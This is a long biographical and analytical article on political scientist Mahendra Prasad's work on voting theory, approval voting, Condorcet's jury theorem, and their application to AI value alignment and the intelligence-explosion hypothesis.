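# Mahendra Prasad: a political scientist's work on voting theory and AI value alignment

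## Prasad's career and the voting problem he started from

Mahendra Prasad is a political scientist, trained at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on voting theory and on AI value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour agree with human values. The two subjects are connected because people disagree about values, so aligning an AI system with more than one person requires a way to combine their views. Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences or judgments into a single decision. It dates from the eighteenth century and has mostly concerned elections and juries. Prasad argues that its results also apply to AI, and that approval voting, which lets voters support as many options as they like, deserves much wider use. He has published little, mostly between 2017 and 2019.

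### Education and career

Prasad took a double major in philosophy and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, according to *Mahendra Prasad*, a profile by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes work on emerging technologies. He then studied for a doctorate in political science at Berkeley. In 2012 he had a paper, "Condorcet, Preference, and Judgment", at the New Delhi meeting of the Society for Social Choice and Welfare. Nicolas de Condorcet (1743–1794) was a French mathematician and revolutionary whose 1785 essay on probability and majority decisions helped to found social choice theory.

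AI first appears in his publications five years later, in *Back to the Future* (Prasad, 2017). The paper cites the New Delhi paper and uses Condorcet's mathematics to model an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing growth of knowledge or technology that radically changes human life. Prasad also drafted a working paper on majority rule that year. In 2018 he published a chapter on social choice and value alignment in the collection *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, and in spring 2019 he published *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* in *AI Magazine*. In the author's note to that article, Prasad reports winning an award for best graduate student paper at the fourth annual conference of New York University's Alexander Hamilton Center for Political Economy, but he doesn't give the year or name the paper.

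Much of his public activity since then has been in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. He spoke at its London conference in 2019. The transcript, Prasad's *Rational group decision-making* (2019), is the most accessible statement of his views. In 2020 he revived Berkeley's defunct effective altruism chapter, and he was its president through 2021. On 17 September 2022 he joined a roundtable on effective altruism and political science at the annual meeting of the American Political Science Association (APSA), with Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, and the philosophers Toby Ord and Peter Singer. Before the event, he asked forum readers in *Input Sought For Roundtable with Peter Singer, Toby Ord, and Allan Dafoe* (Prasad, 2022) which questions in American politics mattered most to effective altruism, and which questions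 in effective altruism mattered most to American politics.

Two months after the roundtable, Prasad published *Success Maximization* (2022), a short forum post outside voting theory about a single agent who is unsure which moral view is correct. Under an older rule, "maxipok", the agent maximises the probability of an acceptable outcome, but this assumes that the agent already knows what counts as acceptable. In Prasad's version, the agent multiplies the probability that each definition of moral success is correct by the chance that an action meets it, adds up the products, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent gives one moral view a probability of 0.7 and a rival view 0.3. An action with a 90 percent chance of success by the first view and 10 percent by the second scores 0.66. An action with chances of 70 and 80 percent scores 0.73, so the agent chooses it even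 though the more probable view favours the other action.

Prasad presents this as an alternative to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty. A commenter replied that it is a special case of that theory, in which an outcome has utility 1 if a moral view accepts it and 0 if it does not. The commenter is mathematically correct. Prasad's approach is still distinctive in judging outcomes as acceptable or unacceptable instead of grading them, which is the same kind of judgment voters make under approval voting.

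Prasad's present position is unclear. The undated Foresight profile, written after the 2022 roundtable, describes him as a PhD candidate. So does *2024 CFP for APSA*, a call for proposals in which he and Nicholas Emery-Xu, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, offered to organise sessions at the association's September 2024 meeting. The available sources do not record a completed dissertation or a later academic post.

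### The connection with CHAI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), founded in 2016, also has its headquarters at Berkeley. In its progress report, CHAI (2020) said it aimed to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", which humans would still control even if the systems matched or exceeded human decision-making. No available source gives Prasad a post there, though his subject and university might suggest one.

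The source linking Prasad to the centre by name is a CHAI news item, *UC Berkeley AI Value Alignment Speaker Series* (2022), about a question-and-answer session with Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*. Prasad organised the series, and the student chapter he had revived hosted it. The programme in EA Berkeley's *AI Value Alignment Speaker Series* (2022) included Rohin Shah of DeepMind on what value alignment is and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute on its limits. Another session covered index investing, an interest of Prasad's; he founded the official Facebook page of the Bogleheads, a community of index investors.

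CHAI gave Prasad no title in its notice, but this proves little about whether he was affiliated with the centre. Neighbouring items mentioned "CHAI's Jonathan Stray" and "CHAI's Michael Dennis" but used no such label for Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded CHAI. The people page is better evidence, because it includes former interns as well as current members, and it did not list Prasad in September 2026. CHAI has, however, described Wes Holliday, who also works on social choice and alignment, as an affiliate. An informal or short-lived tie could still have been left off the people page.

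Prasad knew the work of people around the centre. He and Emery-Xu report that they organised APSA sessions with Russell, and in his 2019 talk he cited a course that Russell and Andrew Critch taught at Berkeley in fall 2018, "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence". By his count, 25 of its 28 sessions (89 percent, though he gave the figure as 93) dealt with two or more interacting agents. He used the course to argue that research on systems of many agents matters for controlling advanced AI as well as for improving human decisions, but citing it doesn't show that he was a member of the centre.

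Prasad's own papers approach AI alignment through Condorcet's ideas. He wrote the New Delhi paper five years before his first known publication on AI. In the 2019 article, he discusses value alignment only near the end, where he suggests that a group might judge moral claims more reliably than its members could alone.

### Value alignment as a political problem

EA Berkeley defined value alignment in its announcement of the speaker series as the problem of ensuring that AI agents act consistently with the values of their "human principals". The term "principal" comes from the principal–agent problem in economics and politics, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal but may serve its own ends instead. Shareholders face this problem with managers, and citizens with governments.

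Prasad also applies the vocabulary of AI alignment to elections. On 17 September 2021 the *San Francisco Chronicle* published his article on California's recall elections, which ask voters whether to remove the governor and, separately, who should take over. In *How to avoid California recall disasters*, a forum post introducing the article, Prasad wrote that the state had narrowly escaped replacing a governor whom 49 percent of voters supported with a candidate who had the votes of only 25 percent. He called this a "value alignment failure". The escape was less narrow than he suggested, since Governor Gavin Newsom kept his post with about 62 percent of the vote, but the rules did allow such an outcome.

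Aligning an AI with one principal means finding out what that person wants and acting on it. When there are many principals, they may not all want the same thing, so the designer has to decide what counts as the group's will. Majority rule is the obvious choice, but it doesn't always give an answer. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by a majority.

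### Condorcet's paradox

Majority rule works smoothly when there are two options. Prasad's talk shows what can happen with three options, A, B and C, and three voters:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 rank A above B, so a majority prefers A to B. Voters 1 and 2 rank B above C, so a majority prefers B to C. Voters 2 and 3 rank C above A, so a majority also prefers C to A, whereas a consistent person who preferred A to B and B to C would prefer A to C. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the group has no best choice, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

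The missing property is called transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. More voters do not restore it. Prasad's 2017 paper states the example for three equal blocks of any size, so 3,000 voters in blocks of 1,000 produce the same cycle, with each majority 2,000 to 1,000.

Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore decide the result. If the group first votes on A against B, A survives and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, A wins in the end, and if it starts with C against A, B wins. Each winner has a majority in the last round, though the voters' preferences are the same in all three cases.

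Prasad also draws a consequence for Condorcet's larger project, which treated voting as a way to find out what is true. Suppose each voter ranks one claim above another exactly when she thinks it is more likely to be true, and large majorities are almost always right. If such majorities ranked three claims in a cycle, the first would be more probable than the second, the second more probable than the third, and the third more probable than the first, which is impossible.

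Many elections contain no cycle. An option that beats every other in one-to-one majority votes is a Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet method is a voting rule that always elects such an option when there is one. When there is no Condorcet winner, as with the three voters above, a Condorcet method must use some further rule to choose.

### Irrelevant alternatives and Arrow's theorem

Such an additional rule conflicts with a second requirement, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which is that the group's choice between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. Prasad's example is a group of housemates buying a tub of ice cream for a party. The vendor offers vanilla and chocolate, and they pick chocolate. Then the vendor remembers there is also strawberry. The housemates may reasonably stay with chocolate or switch to strawberry, but it would be odd for them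 to switch to vanilla.

The Borda count, a well-known voting rule named after a contemporary of Condorcet, can produce this oddity. It gives points by rank. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose three housemates rank chocolate first, vanilla second and strawberry third, while two others rank vanilla first, strawberry second and chocolate third. Between chocolate and vanilla alone, chocolate wins by three votes to two. When strawberry is added, the house buys vanilla, which gets seven points to chocolate's six and strawberry's two, even though nobody ranked strawberry first.

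Majority preference has the same problem in Condorcet's cycle. Whichever of A, B and C the group selects, a majority prefers one of the other two. Suppose the group selects A. If B dropped out, C would beat A by majority vote, so A was ahead of C only because B was an option. The same reasoning applies if the group selects B or C. A group that follows majority preference must therefore give up either transitivity or IIA.

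The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty extends far beyond majority voting. He considered rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Such a rule had to work for any rankings the voters might hold and place X above Y whenever every voter does. The group's order of X and Y had to depend only on how the voters order those two, which is a version of IIA for rankings. Finally, no single voter's ranking could always prevail. Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all of these conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails because it can return a cycle instead of a ranking, and the Borda count fails because it violates IIA. A dictatorship meets every condition except the last.

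A later result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, applies to any rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings when at least three options can win. Under such a rule, either one voter decides everything or a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting her ranking. Prasad calls the theorem probably the most important in social science.

### How approval voting works

In approval voting, each voter marks every option she approves of, and the option with the most marks wins. In the three-voter example, suppose that voter 1 approves of A and B, voter 2 only of B, and voter 3 only of C. B wins with two approvals, against one each for A and C. The results cannot form a cycle, because the options are ranked by their totals. Approval voting also meets the test of irrelevant alternatives, provided that voters do not change which of the remaining options they approve of when the list changes.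 If A withdraws, B still leads C by two to one.

Approval voting avoids the cycle by collecting approvals instead of rankings. If the three voters keep the same rankings, but voter 1 approves only of A, voter 2 of B and C, and voter 3 only of C, then C wins with two approvals. The rankings alone do not determine this result, because it also depends on how far down her ranking each voter approves. Approval voting therefore falls outside Arrow's framework, which takes rankings as its input, and Prasad calls it a "non-Arrovian" system in *Improving group decision making*, a forum discussion of his working paper. In the *Chronicle*, he told readers that no election method is perfect, including approval voting.

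Prasad also had a historical reason for choosing approval voting. In the 2017 paper, he says that several voting systems would have worked in his model and that he chose approval voting as the closest to Condorcet's own work. He relies on Iain McLean and Fiona Hewitt, who translated Condorcet and saw signs in Condorcet's last manuscript on elections that he was moving from ranked ballots towards approval voting.

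The *Chronicle* article makes the practical case for approval voting, which Fargo, North Dakota, adopted in 2018 and St. Louis in 2020. In St. Louis's 2017 Democratic mayoral primary, when each voter had one vote, Lyda Krewson beat Tishaura Jones 32 percent to 30 in a field of seven. Under approval voting, Jones led a field of four with 57 percent approval and went on to become mayor. The two contests had different candidates, so the rule alone does not explain the change of winner. The figures do show that a winner's recorded support can look much broader when voters can approve more than one candidate.

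Prasad cites the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, as evidence against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates and officials eliminate the weakest one by one. Bob Kiss won although a majority of voters preferred Andy Montroll to him, and the city later repealed the system. But approval voting, which elects the candidate with the most approvals, can also choose a winner when a majority prefers another candidate, because the ballot does not record which of two acceptable candidates a voter likes better.

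## Majority rule as consent: the case for approval voting

In his 2019 talk, Prasad gave an example in which the option that a majority likes less seems to be the right choice. Three friends are ordering one pizza. Two prefer pepperoni to cheese but would gladly eat either. The third, perhaps a vegetarian, will eat only cheese. Pepperoni wins on preference by two to one, but cheese wins on approvals by three to two because everyone can eat it.

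Prasad distinguishes two meanings of "majority rule." Under majority preference, the standard reading since roughly the 1950s, one option beats another if more voters rank it higher. Under what he calls consent of the majority, the winner is the option that the most voters are willing to accept. He compares each option to a contract that a voter may or may not be willing to sign. In his 2019 preprint *A Re-Interpretation of the Normative Foundations of Majority Rule*, he argues that the usual justifications of majority rule extend beyond two options if it means consent, but not if it means preference.

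The name "consent of the majority" slightly overstates what approval voting guarantees. If three options get approvals from 40, 35 and 30 percent of voters, the first wins even though 60 percent did not approve it. The pizza result also depends on the two pepperoni lovers approving both pizzas. If they approve only pepperoni, it wins by two to one and they get the pizza they prefer.

Still, consent may help explain why minorities comply with majority decisions. Novak (2014) argues in *Majority Rule*, a survey of the field, that scholars have paid too little attention to this question. On Prasad's reading, some people who wanted another option have nonetheless accepted the winner, which gives them a reason to comply.

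### Prasad's reading of Rousseau

Prasad finds the idea of consent in Locke, Rousseau, Condorcet and Rawls. In the talk he concentrated on Rousseau, who wrote that when a law comes before the assembly, the question is "if it is conformable or not to the general will". This looks to Prasad like a request for consent, because it is a yes-or-no question about a single proposal. He pointed out that Rousseau doesn't ask whether the law conforms better than the status quo does, which would be a question about preference.

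But Prasad's quotation omits words that count against him. Rousseau says there that the assembly asks the people what they judge the general will to be, not exactly whether they approve or reject the proposal. He adds that a citizen in the minority was mistaken. Other scholars have therefore connected the passage with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which large majorities of honest, independent and reasonably well-informed voters are almost always right. Estlund, Waldron and colleagues debated that connection in a 1989 exchange. Rousseau's wording does suit a yes-or-no ballot, but a yes vote is closer to a judgment about the general will than to an act of consent.

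### Four defences of majority rule

Prasad's preprint starts from four defences of majority rule between two options. The argument from fairness is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. It has four conditions:

- Decisiveness: the rule gives a result, either a winner or a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: the result depends on the votes and not on who cast them.
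- Neutrality: the rule treats the options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and a voter changes her vote in its favour, it wins outright.

Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. If the totals are equal, switching every vote leaves them unchanged, but neutrality requires the switch to reverse any winner, so the result must be a tie. One vote then breaks the tie, and further votes for the same side cannot undo its win.

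The argument from truth is the jury theorem, and the argument from utility is the Rae–Taylor theorem, named after the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor, who published their results in 1969. They considered a person who doesn't know which proposals will come up or which side she will take. If every voter is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, independently of the others, simple majority gives her at least as good a chance of getting the result she voted for as any other rule that requires a fixed number of votes. With three voters, her chance is 3/4 under majority rule and 5/8 if a proposal needs all three votes. Majority rule does better because it always satisfies the larger side, which maximises expected utility if each person gains equally from getting her way.

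The last defence is contractarian. Majority rule maximises the number of self-determined voters, meaning those who live under a decision they chose themselves.

### From two options to many

All four defences fail for majority preference when the voters' rankings form a Condorcet cycle. The rule is then not decisive, and using another rule to break the deadlock violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Whichever option wins, a majority prefers some rival, so by the arguments from utility and self-determination, the winner should be replaced, and so should its replacement. The argument from truth fails because the majority's judgments contradict one another.

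Approval voting cannot produce such a cycle. It satisfies as many voters as possible, if a voter counts as satisfied whenever she approves of the winner. It also maximises self-determination, if a voter counts as self-determined whenever she consents to the winner. For the argument from truth, each option can be treated as a separate yes-or-no question.

Prasad's talk included a fifth, statistical defence. Duncan Black's median voter theorem shows that if the options lie on a line and voters prefer those nearer to their own position, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Prasad's substitute represents each voter by the set of options she approves of, so the options don't have to lie on a line. The winner is the option that belongs to the most sets.

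The extensions from utility, self-determination and statistics are nearly true by definition, and they discard information. Suppose the two friends who prefer pepperoni each get 10 units of utility from it and 4 from cheese, while the third gets 10 from cheese and none from pepperoni. Pepperoni produces 20 units in total and cheese 18, but cheese wins the approval vote. One reader of Prasad's summary of the paper objected that the best candidate is the one with the greatest sum of utilities. Approval voting finds that candidate only if voters always gain about the same amount from an option they approve.

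Prasad's extension of May's theorem is more ambitious. The domain of a voting rule is the set of preferences that voters are allowed to have. Given Arrow's theorem, one can ask how much the domain must be restricted before an acceptable rule works. Prasad claims that, among rules of Arrow's type, an "Arrovian version of approval voting" needs the least restriction to satisfy May's four conditions and IIA.

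### The dispute over the Arrovian version

To bring approval voting into Arrow's framework, Prasad had to turn approvals into rankings. In the forum discussion of his working paper, a critic called this a "sleight-of-hand redefinition". The critic argued that Prasad renames approval voting and assumes that ballots express all of voters' preferences, so that each voter in effect ranks her approved options equal first and all the others equal last. The critic thought that if Arrow's axioms fit approval voting only under such an assumption, theorists should look for different axioms.

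Prasad answered that the argument is a reductio ad absurdum. Its target is William Riker, a political scientist who argued in 1982 that Arrow's theorem undermines the idea that elections express the people's will. Prasad grants more or less everything that Riker and Arrow assume about voting systems and concludes that majority rule survives as approval voting. He added that he hoped to say more about voting systems outside Arrow's framework in a later draft.

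That may be a fair reply to Riker, but it doesn't show that consent is better than preference. Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, studied voters who sort options into just two classes. For these voters, approval voting and majority preference give the same result. A voter who approves of both A and B, or of neither, is indifferent between them and doesn't affect a majority vote between the two. Every other voter prefers the one they approve of, so A has more approvals than B exactly when more voters prefer A to B. Maniquet and Mongin also proved that approval voting is the only rule for such voters that meets IIA and anonymity and follows the group whenever it is unanimous, whether in preference or in indifference.

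Prasad is therefore right that approval voting can meet conditions like Arrow's. But if voters have only two levels of preference, majority preference meets the same conditions, because it is then the same rule as approval voting. The two readings of majority rule differ only when voters have finer preferences than their ballots record. The pizza friends have such preferences, and the Arrovian version does not cover them.

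### When approvals change

Approval voting satisfies IIA only if voters' approvals stay fixed when the list of options changes. Suppose five voters are choosing between A and B. Three approve only of A and two only of B, so A wins. Then C, which all five dislike, is added. Compared with C, B seems acceptable to the three supporters of A, so they now approve of both A and B. B wins by five approvals to three, although C received none and no voter changed her preference between A and B.

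Voters could prevent this by judging every option against a fixed standard. But then a voter who finds both A and B acceptable adds one vote to each total, so she has no say when the choice is between those two, even if she strongly prefers A. Many voters would probably not accept this in a real two-way race, and once they compare the options with each other, IIA is no longer guaranteed.

### Rival theorems

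Robert Goodin and Christian List had already extended May's theorem in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) without forcing approval ballots into Arrow's framework. They let the ballot determine what information the voting rule can use. If each voter may name only one option, plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins, is the only rule that meets May's conditions for any number of options.

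For approval ballots, Goodin and List needed a slightly stronger version of anonymity. The ordinary version also permits a rule that gives a voter's approvals half weight if she approves of two options. They excluded such rules by requiring, in effect, a separate ballot paper and ballot box for each option, so that nobody can see which approvals came from the same voter. Approval voting is then the only rule that meets the conditions.

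This result, which came 13 years before Prasad's preprint, is good support for approval voting when voters already have approval ballots. It is much weaker support for adopting those ballots, because the same kind of theorem favours plurality rule, the method Prasad most wants to replace, when voters can name only one candidate. A defender of approval voting has to argue separately that its ballot collects the right information.

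The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin start from a similar point to Prasad but reach an opposing conclusion. *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (2020) builds on their 2008 study of which voting rule meets a list of attractive conditions on the widest class of domains. The conditions are anonymity, neutrality, decisiveness, IIA, the Pareto principle (an option cannot win if everyone prefers another available one) and ordinality (only voters' rankings affect the result). Majority preference meets all six on every domain without a Condorcet cycle, and it meets them on any domain where another rule does. In their framework, approval voting satisfies IIA but not ordinality.

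Both theorems can be correct because they cover different voters. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that no voter is indifferent between any two options, whereas the Arrovian version of approval voting treats voters as indifferent among all the options they approve of. Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption is more natural for voters who can rank the candidates, while Prasad's is more natural for voters who only sort them into acceptable and unacceptable.

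Dasgupta and Maskin also prove that a decisive rule under which voters never gain by misreporting their preferences must depend on rankings alone. Under approval voting, voters can gain this way, like the two friends who could get pepperoni by hiding their willingness to eat cheese. This incentive to vote strategically disappears if voters have only two levels of preference, but then, as Maniquet and Mongin showed, approval voting has no advantage over majority preference.

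Scholars also disagree about how much Condorcet cycles matter in practice. In a draft from March 2020, Dasgupta and Maskin wrote that evidence from countries where voters rank candidates, such as Australia and Ireland, suggests that there is nearly always an option that beats all the others. They added that a cycle among three candidates cannot occur if voters rank one of them first or last but never second, as voters seem to have done with Donald Trump in 2016. If cycles are that rare, Prasad's main complaint against majority preference loses much of its practical force, though it may still matter in theory. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that even if cycles are rare, their rarity does not answer Riker.

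### The 2016 Republican race

Prasad's main evidence from real politics is a series of NBC News/Wall Street Journal polls of Republican primary voters in 2015 and 2016. The pollsters asked voters for their first choice and whether they could see themselves supporting each candidate for president. Prasad, who credits the comparison to an article by Mohit Shetty, treats the first question as a plurality vote and the second as an approval vote. The first-choice figures come from TheBlaze's *New National WSJ/NBC News Poll Illuminates State of GOP Field* (2016) for March and from NBC Bay Area for April. The figures for possible support come from the tables published by NBC News/Wall Street Journal (2016).

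| Percent of Republican primary voters | First choice, March | Could support, March | First choice, April | Could support, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 30 | 56 | 40 | 61 |
| Ted Cruz | 27 | 67 | 35 | 63 |
| John Kasich | 22 | 64 | 24 | 61 |
| Marco Rubio | 20 | not in the April tables | withdrawn | withdrawn |

Trump had the most first-choice support in both March and April. When Prasad ranks the candidates by how many voters were willing to support them, Trump is last of four in March and tied for last of three in April. The March result is stronger evidence because Trump trailed Cruz by 11 points. In April, only two points separated the three candidates in a sample of 310 with a margin of error of 5.57 points, so their order means little.

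Prasad's claims about the whole series need qualification. He says that Trump led on first choices in every poll from July 2015, but Ben Carson was ahead in late October and Cruz in February. He also says that Trump never had the most potential supporters. In September and October 2015 Trump had more than both Cruz and Kasich, so for those months the claim depends on candidates who later dropped out.

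Poll answers are also weak evidence of how people would vote in an approval election. A respondent loses nothing by saying she could see herself supporting three candidates, but a Cruz voter in a real approval election might leave out Kasich to help Cruz. Candidates would campaign differently, because each would have a reason to seek approval from a rival's supporters. And the poll was national, while the nomination depended on delegates won state by state.

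The same tables show how far approvals can move. The share of Republican primary voters who could see themselves supporting Kasich rose from 22 percent in December 2015 to 64 percent by the following March. Name recognition explains part of the rise, since the share who didn't know his name fell from 22 percent to 8. But the share who said they could not support him also fell, from 53 percent to 28, as rivals left the race. The campaign also changed opinions in those months, so the polls cannot isolate the effect of the smaller field, but they make it hard to assume that approvals stay fixed while the options change.

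The polls do not favour consent over majority preference either. In another March survey, ABC News/Washington Post's *Trump Hits a Wall Within the GOP* (2016), Trump again led on first choices, with 34 percent, but came last on the share of Republicans who would be satisfied with him as nominee, with 51 percent. He also lost one-to-one contests, to Cruz by 54 percent to 41 and to Rubio by 51 to 45, though the pollsters did not consider Rubio's lead statistically significant. Dasgupta and Maskin use the same race to argue for majority preference, noting that Trump did not win a majority in any of his first 17 primary victories. Both sides blame vote-splitting under plurality rule, which either of their methods might have corrected.

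Prasad says that approval voting favours neither party, and that it would probably have helped the Republican presidential candidate in 1992 and the Democrat in 2000. It doesn't always hurt Trump either. For its *2024 GOP Presidential Primary Poll* (2023), Change Research asked 404 likely Republican primary voters to choose every candidate they approved of. 75 percent chose Trump, about the same share as chose Ron DeSantis.

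### A failed prediction

As a test of his view of plurality voting, Prasad predicted in the 2019 talk that no candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination would win a majority of regular delegates, leaving the decision to unelected superdelegates or a contested convention. He was wrong. Joe Biden passed the required 1,991 delegates in early June 2020 and finished with about 2,700 of the 3,979.

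The field was as crowded as Prasad expected, but it narrowed just before the large round of primaries on 3 March, when Pete Buttigieg and Amy Klobuchar, who were competing with Biden for moderate voters, withdrew and endorsed him. Republicans had failed to unite like this against Trump four years earlier. Vote-splitting therefore depends on what candidates and parties do as well as on the voting rule. The failed forecast isn't evidence against approval voting itself, under which the moderates wouldn't have needed to coordinate.

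### How much Prasad claims

Although Prasad is enthusiastic about approval voting, his preprint recommends that theorists explore several interpretations of majority rule besides majority preference. In his summary for the online discussion, he wrote that readers should not conclude that approval voting is the one correct interpretation. He wanted to show only that the standard defences of majority rule extend to choices among many options under at least one interpretation. Other interpretations he listed include plurality rule and the Borda count.

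In the talk, he went further and called approval voting "probably the best norm" for combining information democratically, as a rule of thumb. The summary of a later presentation, Prasad's *Background conditions for altruistic intelligence explosions*, describes it as "a significantly better tool" for group decisions with a single winner. The theorems don't prove that approval voting is better, because that depends on how voters would use an approval ballot and on whether a group should care more about what its members can accept or what they like best.

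## When voting finds the truth: Condorcet and the intelligence explosion

A group can vote to settle what it will accept or to find out what is true. Jurors, for example, vote on whether the defendant committed the crime, and their verdict is right or wrong regardless of what anyone prefers. Condorcet's jury theorem is about such questions. It is the source of the argument from truth for majority rule and the starting point for Prasad's work on the intelligence explosion.

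### The jury theorem

Suppose that n voters, where n is odd, vote on a statement that is either true or false. Each has the same probability p of judging it correctly, judges independently of the others and votes honestly. The probability that the majority is right is

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with one term for every k greater than n/2.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n, so each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. If three voters are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, which makes 0.648 in total. Larger groups do better, as long as p is above one half:

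| Number of voters | Majority right if p = 0.4 | Majority right if p = 0.51 | Majority right if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.515 | 0.648 |
| 11 | 0.247 | 0.527 | 0.753 |
| 101 | 0.021 | 0.580 | 0.979 |

Adding two voters to an odd-sized group shows why. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. In such a close vote, all the votes but one cancel out, and the remaining vote is right with probability p. The newcomers therefore turn a wrong result into a right one with probability (1 − p)p², and a right result into a wrong one with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger exactly when p is above one half, and in that case the majority's accuracy tends to 1 as n grows.

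A large group is very likely to reach the right answer even if each member is only slightly better than chance. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, provided that the voters are independent.

### What copying does

Suppose each voter is right 60 percent of the time, but on 30 percent of questions they all copy one leader, who is no better informed than they are. On those questions, the group is also right 60 percent of the time. Even if it is always right on the others, its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.88, and adding voters cannot raise it further.

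The result is worse if the voters decide separately when to copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, describes a classic model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. If that probability is 0.3 on every question and the leader is wrong, a follower is right only if she judges for herself and gets it right, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. That is below one half, so the majority in a large group is almost always wrong when the leader is, and the group is right no more often than the leader, 60 percent of the time. When voters who judge for themselves are right 60 percent of the time, a large group loses its advantage over the leader once the chance of copying exceeds one in six.

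Voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence. A secret ballot doesn't help jurors who have all heard the same convincing liar. If the evidence misleads people in one case out of ten, even an enormous jury will be right only about 90 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore rejects the idea that huge groups become infallible, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups are often more reliable. A possible exception is a group in which each new member brings new evidence, such as chemists who run separate experiments on the same liquid. Even then, a hidden property of the liquid might spoil all the tests.

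### The preschool and the bully

Prasad calls the circumstances in which people vote "background conditions". In his 2019 talk, he illustrated them with a class of three-year-olds deciding when to cross a road. The children know little about traffic, and one four-year-old bullies the rest into adopting his opinion. Majority rule would work badly here because the children's votes all reflect a single, poorly informed opinion.

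Prasad uses the class to ask which rule suits a given set of conditions. His answer here is dictatorship by the teacher, who knows how to cross a road. He then asks which conditions would suit a given rule. If the children are to decide for themselves, someone has to teach them about traffic and reduce the bully's influence over them. This might take years, but by the age of eight they could perhaps judge well enough.

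If voters are independent, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule gives each voter a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is her probability of being right. A teacher who is right 99 percent of the time gets a weight of about 4.6, and a child who is right 55 percent of the time gets 0.2, so the teacher outvotes twenty such children who all disagree with her. A voter who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight. That fits Prasad's remark that Condorcet also found conditions in which a group should follow the minority. If 101 voters are each right only 40 percent of the time, the minority is right about 98 percent of the time.

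The preschool is an easy case because everyone can see who the adult is. Citizens disagree about who the experts are, and the philosopher David Estlund argues that nobody can identify them with enough certainty to justify excluding everyone else from power. That makes changing the conditions more attractive than choosing a dictator.

### Condorcet and the intelligence explosion

In his 2019 article in *AI Magazine*, Prasad argues that Condorcet was the first to model an intelligence explosion mathematically, the first to describe history as accelerating in this way, and the first to make predictions that later writers repeated. Accounts of the intelligence explosion usually begin in the twentieth century. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than humans could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

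Condorcet described accelerating progress and made predictions that resemble modern ones in his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, published in 1795, after his death. In the last chapter, titled "10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man" in an online edition of the 1796 translation, he writes that science improves teaching and that better teaching speeds up science in turn. He says a young man leaving school may already know more mathematics than Newton did. He expects the average length of life to keep rising, though he denies that people will become immortal, and he thinks education might improve the mind's physical basis.

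Prasad's claim about the mathematical model is harder to defend. He describes a "virtuous cycle" in which a small rise in voters' knowledge (p) or number (n) makes the group much more accurate. The more accurate group then develops better teaching, which raises p, and better medicine and technology, which raise n. He calls the point that accuracy climbs towards "Condorcet's singularity".

But the jury theorem compares groups of different sizes, such as 3 and 101, on a single question. It includes no feedback by which a correct answer would improve later voters. Prasad takes the feedback from Condorcet's other writings. In the Tenth Epoch, it works through schools, scientific methods and the number of people who study. Condorcet estimates that scarcely one talented person in fifty receives the necessary instruction, so wider schooling would produce many more scientists. This process doesn't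 require voting, and Condorcet doesn't mention the jury theorem there. He does recommend applying probability to morals and politics, but he says this work is still in its "first rudiments".

Prasad can reply that he understands majority rule to include scientific councils, public opinion and everyday groups as well as elections, so the growth of scientific agreement might count as a majority decision. But people copy each other most in those informal settings.

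The theorem also fits only one version of Condorcet's optimism. Condorcet distinguished between growth that approaches a limit without passing it and growth that eventually exceeds any limit, and he said that nobody yet knew which kind human improvement would be. A group's accuracy can only grow in the first way, because a probability cannot exceed 1. An explosion of knowledge would also involve new questions and discoveries, which the theorem does not measure. In the 2017 paper, Prasad defines an intelligence explosion more carefully. He requires only that many beliefs become much more probable in a short time, and he calls this a necessary condition.

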